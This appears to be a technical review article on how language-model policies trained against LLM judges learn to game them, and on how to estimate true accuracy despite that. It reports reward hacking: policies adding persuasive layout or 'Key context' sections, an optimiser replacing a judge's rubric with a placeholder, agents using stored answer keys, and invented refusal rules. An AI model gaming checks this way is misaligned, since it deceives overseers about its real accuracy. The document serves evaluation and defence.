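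Even when a gate scores every right answer above every wrong one, the policy with the highest average reward may not be the most accurate. *EnGRICH* (2026), which uses a gate to train judges, makes this point about its own reward. A right verdict earns 1 plus a bonus for good reasoning, and a wrong one earns nothing. Suppose the bonus can reach 1. A model that is right 90% of the time, with an average bonus of 0.2 on its right verdicts, earns 1.08 on average, while one that is right 80% of the time with an average bonus of 0.9 earns 1.52. Keeping the bonus small limits how much accuracy a model can lose and still earn a higher reward.

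*AdvancedIF* tested an extreme version in which every criterion is a gate, so an answer earns 1 if it meets them all and 0 otherwise. The model trained this way scored 58.1, compared with 53.6 for training with partial credit. The benchmark uses the same all-or-nothing scoring, which favours the model trained on it. But partial credit did better on instructions that carry over from earlier in a conversation (64.4 against 56.4). In mathematics, the reward that reduced miracle steps gave graded credit for the whole solution, so a strict gate isn't the only way to improve accuracy.

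### Hiding the reasoning from the judge

If explanations make judges lenient, a developer could show the judge only the conclusion. Tests by Cai and colleagues and in *Gaming the Judge* suggest that this mostly makes the judge stricter on both good and bad work. Neither test involved training, so they don't show what a policy would learn if the judge never saw its reasoning.

Hiding the reasoning from the judge makes most sense when the judge has a reference answer and only needs to compare two conclusions. It would also stop a policy from earning credit with an impressive trace, but the policy can move the persuasive text into the visible answer, as Su's model did with its "Key context" sections. For a medical or scientific question, the explanation is often part of what the user asked for, and the judge has to see it to check it.

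The judge's own reasoning is easier to change. Zhang and colleagues varied whether the judge wrote its critique before the verdict, after it or not at all, and had a stronger model, GPT-OSS-120B, grade the trained policies. Putting the verdict before the critique gave the best policy in 12 of 16 settings. They suggest that a bad critique written first can lead a weak judge to the wrong verdict. Ratings from 0 to 10 trained better policies than true-or-false verdicts in 10 of 16 comparisons, although ratings made the stronger of the two training judges less accurate. Finer scores separate answers that would otherwise tie, so a format can help training without making the judge more accurate.

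### Who checked the results

For each main repair, a model other than the training judge scored the final policies, but the checks differ in how independent they were.

| Repair | Training judge | Later judge | Other checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random dropout (*Rubric Dropout*) | GPT-4o-mini | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | None |
| Attack and repair (Yang and colleagues) | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4.1 | None |
| Criteria added online (Rezaei and colleagues) | GPT-4.1-mini | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Science and mathematics answers |
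| DynamicRubric | Qwen3-8B | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-4.1 | Mathematics, science and code; live users |
| Vetoes on tricks (Li and colleagues) | Qwen2.5-72B | Gemini 3 Pro | None |
| Anti-gaming criteria (*AdvancedIF*) | Trained Llama 4 Maverick | o3-mini | Instructions a program can check |

RubricArmor had the least independent check, because its two judges come from the same family. *Rubric Dropout* has the most direct evidence about gaming, because it tracked both judges throughout training and measured how often the training judge gave credit when the reference judge did not. For the 8-billion-parameter model in science, 50% dropout lowered that rate from 37.3% to 29.5% of criteria, which is still a great deal of false credit.

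Only DynamicRubric was tested with people using the trained model. WeChat, the Chinese messaging service, compared that model with its predecessor in its search tool and found significant increases in searches, time spent and positive reactions, but published no figures. People may spend longer with an answer because it is more useful or more engaging, so these measures are weak evidence of accuracy.

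The checks against known answers are more relevant to correctness, and they mostly showed small gains. *AdvancedIF*'s score on instructions that a program can check rose from 89.9 to 90.0, though there was little room for improvement. DynamicRubric's policies consistently outperformed the untrained model in mathematics, science and coding. That comparison shows that the whole training process helped, but it doesn't separate the benefit of changing the rubric from that of training on rubrics at all.

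## How to measure accuracy with a judge that models have adapted to

A policy trained against a judge writes more of the wrong answers that the judge accepts, so the judge's error rates from before training no longer apply. A developer can still estimate the policy's accuracy by having people label a random sample of its current answers. The judge's verdicts can make this estimate more precise without more labels if the judge still separates right answers from wrong ones, but they add almost nothing if it has been badly gamed.

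### Correcting the judged rate

The pass-rate formula used earlier for best-of-*n* selection goes from accuracy to judged rate. Solving it for accuracy gives

$$\text{true accuracy} = \frac{\text{judged rate} - \text{FPR}}{\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}}$$

where TPR and FPR are again the shares of right and wrong answers that the judge accepts. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to LLM judges. One of their examples is a judge that accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. It overstates the accuracy of any model that is right less than 75% of the time and understates it above that point. A model that is right 20% of the time would get a judged rate of 42%, and the correction turns this back into (0.42 − 0.30)/0.60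 = 20%.

The correction suits tasks where nothing has adapted to the judge. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), GPT-5.4 judged whether pairs of items from different reviewers were similar. On 164 labelled pairs, it recognised 61 of the 70 similar ones and 91 of the 94 dissimilar ones. The researchers used these rates to correct its verdicts on a set of 65,704 pairs. They note that this assumes the same error rates across the whole set.

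Training a policy against the judge breaks that assumption. In the run described in *When the Judge Gets Played*, GPT-4o accepted 31.3% of a trained model's answers, but only 6.7% of all its answers contained the reference answer. The published rates imply that 10 of the 150 answers contained the reference. GPT-4o accepted 7 of those 10 and 40 of the other 140. The table shows the 31.3% corrected with four sets of error rates.

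| Source of the error rates | TPR | FPR | Corrected accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed, typical of a good judge before training | 0.95 | 0.05 | 29% |
| Measured on the untrained model's answers | 0.58 | 0.007 | 53% |
| Assumed TPR, FPR from the trained model's answers | 0.95 | 0.286 | 4% |
| Both measured on the trained model's answers | 0.70 | 0.286 | 7% |

With the assumed rates, the correction barely reduces the error, and the rates measured on the untrained model increase it. GPT-4o accepted only 7 of that model's 12 right answers and 1 of its 138 wrong ones, so it looked strict, and the formula raises the score to compensate. Updating the FPR alone brings the estimate close to the truth. The last row matches the 6.7% exactly only because its rates come from the same 150 answers. All the measured rates are rough because they are based on few right answers.

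Stale rates can also make training look useful when it wasn't. Correcting with the assumed rates lowers the untrained model's judged rate from 5.3% to 0.4%, so training would seem to have raised accuracy by 29 points. When most answers are wrong and the developer's figures describe a good judge, each point that the FPR rises unnoticed adds about one point to the corrected accuracy.

Lee and colleagues show that their correction stays valid when the share of right answers differs between the labelled set and the test set. Their proof requires the judge to treat both right and wrong answers as it did in the labelled set. Optimising a model against the judge violates this requirement because it changes how the judge treats wrong answers.

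### When correction is worse than counting

Even up-to-date error rates may be too imprecise to help. The correction divides by TPR − FPR, or Youden's *J*, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that accepts right and wrong answers equally often. Dividing by a small *J* magnifies any error in the measured rates.

Suppose someone labels 100 random answers from the trained model above and uses them to estimate both rates. Lee and colleagues' variance formula then gives the corrected accuracy a 95% margin of error of about 21 points, even if the judge grades an unlimited number of further answers. Estimating accuracy directly, as the share of the same 100 answers that are right, gives a margin of about 5 points.

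Lee and colleagues work out when the corrected judge beats a simple count with the same number of labels. If the judge is equally good at accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones, it must do both more than 85% of the time. Just above that threshold, it helps only with models that are right about half the time. At 90%, it helps with models that are between 17% and 83% accurate. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena votes met the condition, but GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval, so whether the correction helps depends on the task as well as the judge.

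### Comparing two models

Developers often want to know whether one model is better than another, or whether training improved a model. Using a single set of error rates for both models takes less work, but it can make the comparison worse. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on multiple-choice questions with known answers. The table shows Gemma's estimated lead in percentage points, with Mistral Large as the judge and 95% intervals in brackets.

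| Method | Biology | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | +0.3 |
| Raw judge scores | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) |
| Corrected with shared error rates | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) |
| Corrected with each model's own rates | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) |
| Prediction-powered inference | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) |

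In biology, Gemma was the better model, but the raw scores put it well behind, and the shared correction put it further behind. When the correction uses the same rates for both models, the FPR cancels out of the difference, and the correction just divides the raw difference by *J*. Qwen's *J* in biology was 0.382, so the correction turned a difference of −12.7 into about −33. For any judge with a positive *J*, sharing the rates can enlarge a wrong difference but can't change its sign.

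The judge had a *J* of only 0.094 on Gemma's biology answers, so it barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones. Nobody had trained either model against this judge. A comparison between a policy trained against the judge and its earlier version is likely to be less reliable, because training changes the judge's error rates on only the later version.

Fiedler recommends reporting each model's *J* and the difference between them, with intervals. These figures can reveal a problem but can't establish that a result is correct. In mathematics, the interval for the difference in *J* included zero, yet the shared correction gave the wrong model a confident lead when the two were nearly tied.

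### Prediction-powered inference

The method in the last row of that table, prediction-powered inference (PPI), combines many judge scores with a small random sample of trusted labels. It measures the judge's overall bias on the sample and subtracts it:

$$\text{estimate} = \text{judged rate on unlabelled answers} + (\text{labelled accuracy} - \text{judged rate on labelled answers})$$

Suppose a judge accepts 31% of a policy's answers to 10,000 questions. Experts label 200 further answers, chosen at random, and find that 7% are right, while the judge accepts 32% of the same 200. The judge overstates accuracy by 25 points on this sample, so the policy's estimated accuracy is 31 − 25 = 6%.

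PPI makes no assumption about how the judge errs. Any trick the policy has learned shows up in the labelled sample in proportion to how often the policy uses it. The sample has to be random and come from the policy under test. Labels on answers from an earlier checkpoint, or on answers chosen because they looked suspicious, would measure the wrong bias.

The simple version can be less precise than ignoring the judge. With error rates like those of the gamed GPT-4o, the estimate of 6% has a margin of error of about 7 points, while the labelled accuracy of 7% has a margin of 3.5. A refined version, which Fiedler calls PPI++, gives the judge a weight *λ*:

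$$\text{estimate} = \text{labelled accuracy} + \lambda\,(\text{judged rate on unlabelled answers} - \text{judged rate on labelled answers})$$

Setting *λ* to 1 gives the simple version, and setting it to 0 uses only the labels. With plenty of unlabelled answers, the best *λ* is close to the covariance between verdicts and labels divided by the variance of the verdicts. Here it is about 0.12, which gives 7 + 0.12 × (31 − 32) = 6.9%. The margin of error is 3.4 points, barely smaller than with the labels alone.

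### How many labels a judge can save

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that the weighted estimator is the best possible among unbiased ones in this setting. If *ρ* is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true labels, then even unlimited judging can make each label worth at most

$$\frac{1}{1 - \rho^2}$$

labels. The table applies this to three cases, of which the first two are invented.

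| Case | Model's accuracy | TPR | FPR | *ρ* | Each label is worth at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate judge, mediocre model | 50% | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 5.3 labels |
| Judge and model both right 90% of the time | 90% | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.62 | 1.6 labels |
| GPT-4o and the model that gamed it | 7% | 0.70 | 0.286 | 0.22 | 1.05 labels |

Dorner and colleagues' main theorem is that *ρ*² can't exceed one half if the judge agrees with the true labels at least half the time, but no more often than the new model is right. The judge can then at most double the effective number of true labels. In practice, the gain was usually smaller. With yes-or-no verdicts on a set of general-knowledge questions, it exceeded a factor of two only when leading models of the time judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. The gain can be larger when checking an answer is much easier than producing it.

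They also show that a high agreement rate doesn't ensure that a judge ranks models correctly. A judge that agrees with experts on 90% of answers can overstate one model's accuracy by 10 points and understate another's by 10, so agreement alone guarantees the right order only for models more than 20 points apart. A judge can even reverse a ranking completely. This happens if it grades two-choice questions using its own answers as the key, and every model tested correctly answers all the questions that the judge does. The models then differ only on questions the judge gets wrong, where it marks right answers as errors, so the best model scores lowest.

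### Controlling for length and style

Evaluators can also model a judge's bias statistically. *Metric Match* (2026) cites AlpacaEval as a benchmark that introduced a length-controlled score, which uses regression to remove the effect of length on the win rate. Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, ranks models by people's votes and adopted a broader version of this adjustment, which Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang explain in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*.

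The starting point is the Bradley–Terry model, in which each model has a strength and the chance that one beats another depends on the difference. Style control adds a term for each feature:

$$\Pr(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\left(\beta_A - \beta_B + \gamma_1 z_1 + \gamma_2 z_2 + \dots\right)$$

Here *σ* is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability, the *β*s are the models' strengths, and each *γ* is the effect of one style feature. For length, *z* is based on the difference between the two answers' lengths divided by their sum. A 20-token difference therefore counts for much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens (0.33) than between answers of 500 and 520 (0.02). The other features were the numbers of headings, bold passages and lists.

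With these controls, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models at the time, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose. Length had by far the largest effect. Arena's *FAQ* confirms that the site still includes style features in its Bradley–Terry rating model, and Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a similar leaderboard that controls for length, formatting and loading time.

The adjustment can remove real quality. Li and colleagues point out that a step-by-step explanation can make an answer both longer and better, and a regression on votes may count part of that improvement as style. The adjustment can also miss features that nobody listed. Arena's first list did not include emojis or emotional tone, which LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* later added. Training pushes a policy toward whatever the judge rewards, which may well include a feature outside the list,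 such as an invented rule that justifies a refusal.

### Why more comparisons can't separate style from quality

The problem is more basic for individual answers. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* that if each answer has only one fixed style, comparisons between answers can't reveal how much of an answer's success comes from its style. Suppose a judge's verdicts imply a strength of 3 for a formatted answer and 2 for a plain one. The formatted answer may really be better by 1 point, or it may be worse by 1 point and gain 2 from its formatting. Both explanations predict the same verdicts, however many comparisons the judge makes.

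On 48 sets of real verdicts, Xu and colleagues found that every possible value of the style effect fitted the data equally well, and collecting 26 times as many comparisons did not change this. Statistical software still returns a "debiased" score because it starts by assuming that quality and style are unrelated. The correction helped when the correlation between quality and style was low and hurt once the correlation passed a point between 0.22 and 0.60, depending on the set-up. It therefore helped on a benchmark of deliberately misleading answers and hurt on two ordinary benchmarks.

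Arena partly avoids this problem because the same model's answers vary in length from prompt to prompt. The regression can use that variation to estimate an effect of length, but it can't determine whether voters liked the length itself or the content that came with it.

The benefit also depends on how biased the judge is. Xu and colleagues built sets of 30 answers, five of them fully correct, in which extra authoritative-sounding clauses were unrelated to quality. With Llama-3.1-8B as the judge, an ordinary ranking put 50% of the correct answers in its top five, and a corrected ranking put 82%. Leading models had little of this bias to correct. With a simulated unbiased judge, the correction lowered the share of correct answers in the top five from 86% to 79%.

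One proposed method is to show the judge the same content in both a terse and an elaborate form, so that any difference in verdicts must come from style. The other is to obtain trusted labels for at least ten answers and apply the correction only if it improves agreement with those labels.

Evaluators can also use trusted labels to estimate the judge's error rates separately for different kinds of answer. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) includes the judge's true and false positive rates in its estimate, and has a version where those rates can vary between groups. If a policy has learned to add a "Key context" section, an evaluator could measure the false positive rate separately for wrong answers with and without one. Unlike prediction-powered inference (PPI), this requires knowing which feature matters.

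### Telling the judge to ignore presentation

Instructions against bias can damage a judge's ability to tell better answers from worse ones. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) gave judges increasingly strict instructions not to be swayed by citations. The instructions could reduce wins for worse answers that had citations, but they also led some judges to declare ties when a plain answer was better. Under the strictest instructions, the rate at which Claude picked the better plain answer on one test fell by 89 percentage points, and GPT-5.5's fell by 98. A developer who tracked only how often worse answers won would have counted this as a success.

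### Reference answers

The simplest improvement is often to give the judge a correct answer as a reference. Kranti and Vajjala (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, tested judges in three languages and found that without a reference, the judges tended to give wrong answers too much credit. Adding a reference reversed as many as 85% of verdicts in some settings, and human labels for a subset of answers generally supported the changes. Kranti and Vajjala recommend checking a judge on a sample with references before using it without them.

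*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) measured how much a reference answer helps a judge, using 500 pairs. Balanced accuracy, the average of the judge's success rates on right and wrong answers, rose from 0.645 with no help to 0.919 with a reference. Part of this gain is expected, because a correct answer repeats the reference and the judge only has to check whether the two match. Where a program can make that comparison, the paper found the program more precise than any judge.

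A reference is less useful when many answers are acceptable. In tests on 310 summaries, a judge given a reference summary objected to more of the correct sentences, though the increase was clear under only one of two scoring methods. The paper concludes that a reference helps when only one answer is acceptable but does harm when it is one of many acceptable answers. For an essay or a medical explanation, an evaluator could use a reference to check the conclusion and judge the rest of the answer by other criteria.

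Judges don't always follow the reference they are given. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) replaced correct references with wrong ones and found that judges often relied on their own knowledge instead. This could be useful when a reference is out of date, but it means that supplying a reference doesn't guarantee the judge will use it.

### Rewrites and control answers

To test whether a judge responds to form, an evaluator can take a random sample of the policy's answers and rewrite each one without changing its content, once in plain sentences and once with headings and confident explanations. The judge then grades the originals and both rewrites. If its verdicts differ between versions of the same answer, it is responding to form. This test is easy enough to run routinely. The plain version is more informative when the policy may have adapted to the judge, because it removes whatever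 presentation the policy has learned.

Someone also has to check that the rewriting model hasn't corrected any factual errors, for example by comparing the conclusions before and after rewriting, with a program where possible.

A judge can pass this test by ignoring the content. According to *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026), earlier work found that some judges kept the same verdict after edits that shouldn't matter, but also after edits that should have changed it. The evaluator therefore needs a third version that keeps the presentation and changes the conclusion. In the half-life example, this would be the full explanation with 62.5 mg changed to 125 mg. A sound judge gives the first two versions the same verdict and rejects the third.

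*GPBam* (2026), a benchmark of German law exams, has controls that work for long answers. For each case, the judges also grade the reference solution, the reference solution to a different case, and an answer that only repeats the facts. The solution to a different case is well-written legal reasoning with the wrong content. If it scores nearly as high as the correct solution, the judge's scores are a poor measure of whether an answer gets the law right.

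### Withholding the judge as well as the questions

Developers usually reserve some questions for testing, but these don't help measure accuracy if the judge used in training grades them. The layout trick in *When the Judge Gets Played* also worked on questions outside the training set because GPT-4o graded those too.

The test therefore needs a judge and a rubric that the people training the policy can't see or query. Hiding them works only until someone acts on the results. If a team tests ten checkpoints with the hidden judge and releases the highest scorer, it has also selected for that judge's errors. The hidden judge should also come from a different company, though this gives limited protection because judges from different companies often share errors.

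*LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, from the AICET centre at the National University of Singapore, describes a comparison between adding judges and adding labels. Majority votes helped only slightly, and treating an answer as suspect if even a few judges objected worked better. Estimating each judge's error rates on five labelled datasets worked best, cutting the largest error to 1.2 percentage points, half that of the best panel of 14 models.

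*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes cases in which programs repeatedly rewrote prompts to raise a score. In one case, the program was supposed to make a code-grading judge agree better with human ratings on a five-point scale. It replaced the judge's whole rubric with a placeholder. The software could no longer read the judge's output, so it recorded a default score of 3 for everything. The average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the program kept the change. In another case, agents found stored answer keys and passed every test, although their true success rate was 68%.

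Wahi's later system keeps a fixed set of test cases away from the optimiser and raises a warning whenever the training score rises but the score on those cases doesn't. It also includes canary cases, which no honest agent can pass, so a perfect score is evidence of cheating. The warning can fail when the same judge grades both sets. In *When the Judge Gets Played*, for example, both scores would have risen, so the system would not have raised a warning.

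### Judges that can abstain

Some evaluators let the judge decline to give a verdict when it is uncertain. *SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) lets the user limit the error rate among the verdicts the judge does give, for example to 10%. It measures the judge's uncertainty about each pair of answers in a way meant to cancel the judge's preference for one position, then uses labelled pairs to find how much uncertainty it can accept within that limit. *Trust or Escalate* offers a similar guarantee of agreement with people.

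The guarantee in *SCOPE* requires the labelled pairs and the new ones to be exchangeable, meaning that they could have come from the same source in any order. Pairs labelled before training don't meet this condition once the policy has changed. A gamed judge may also show little uncertainty. In *When the Judge Gets Played*, GPT-4o graded each exploited answer five times and gave 95–97% of them the same grade every time, so an abstention rule based on consistency would have kept most of those verdicts.

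Dorner and colleagues warn that abstention can also distort the accuracy estimate, even if every verdict is right. Suppose a policy is right on 300 of 1,000 questions. The judge gives verdicts on the 400 easiest, where the policy is right 240 times, and abstains on the rest. Accuracy calculated from those verdicts alone is 60%, twice the true 30%. To avoid this, people have to label the answers on which the judge abstained, or a random sample of them, and include the results in the estimate.

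### A procedure for a model tuned against a judge

The steps below assume that experts, a program or reliable references can establish whether an answer is right.

1. **Before training, set the test aside.** Fix the questions, the rubric and a judge from another company, and keep all three from anyone who chooses prompts, rewards or checkpoints. Add control answers that must fail, including fluent answers to the wrong question. Run an exposure audit on the training judge if a list of likely tricks exists.

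2. **After training, collect new answers.** Have the final policy and the starting model answer the same questions. Draw a random sample of questions and have experts label both answers without knowing which model wrote them or what any judge decided.

3. **Label enough answers for the claim.** For a model that is right about half the time, 100 labels give a margin of error of about 10 points and 400 give about 5. Using the same questions for both models makes the comparison more precise. If training changes the result on 20% of questions and raises accuracy by 5 points, 400 questions give a margin of 4.4 points for the improvement, compared with about 7 if each model had answered different questions.

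4. **Measure the judge again.** Calculate TPR, FPR and *J* separately for each model. An FPR that is clearly higher for the trained policy suggests that it has adapted to the judge. Do this for the withheld judge too, since the policy's tricks may work on both.

5. **Estimate accuracy from the labels first.** Report the labelled accuracy, then the weighted PPI estimate if it narrows the interval. Don't correct either model's score with rates from the other, from an earlier checkpoint or from the judge's published benchmark results.

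6. **Look for the cause of any gap.** Grade plain, elaborate and deliberately wrong versions of a sample of answers. Read the wrong answers that the judge accepted, because they may share a feature that no style control or audit listed.

7. **Report what the judge's score hid.** Give the raw judged rate beside the labelled accuracy, with the number of labels, the intervals and each model's *J*. Say how many checkpoints anyone compared on the withheld test. If *J* is low or differs between the models, Fiedler's advice is to weaken the claim rather than look for an estimator that gives a better answer.
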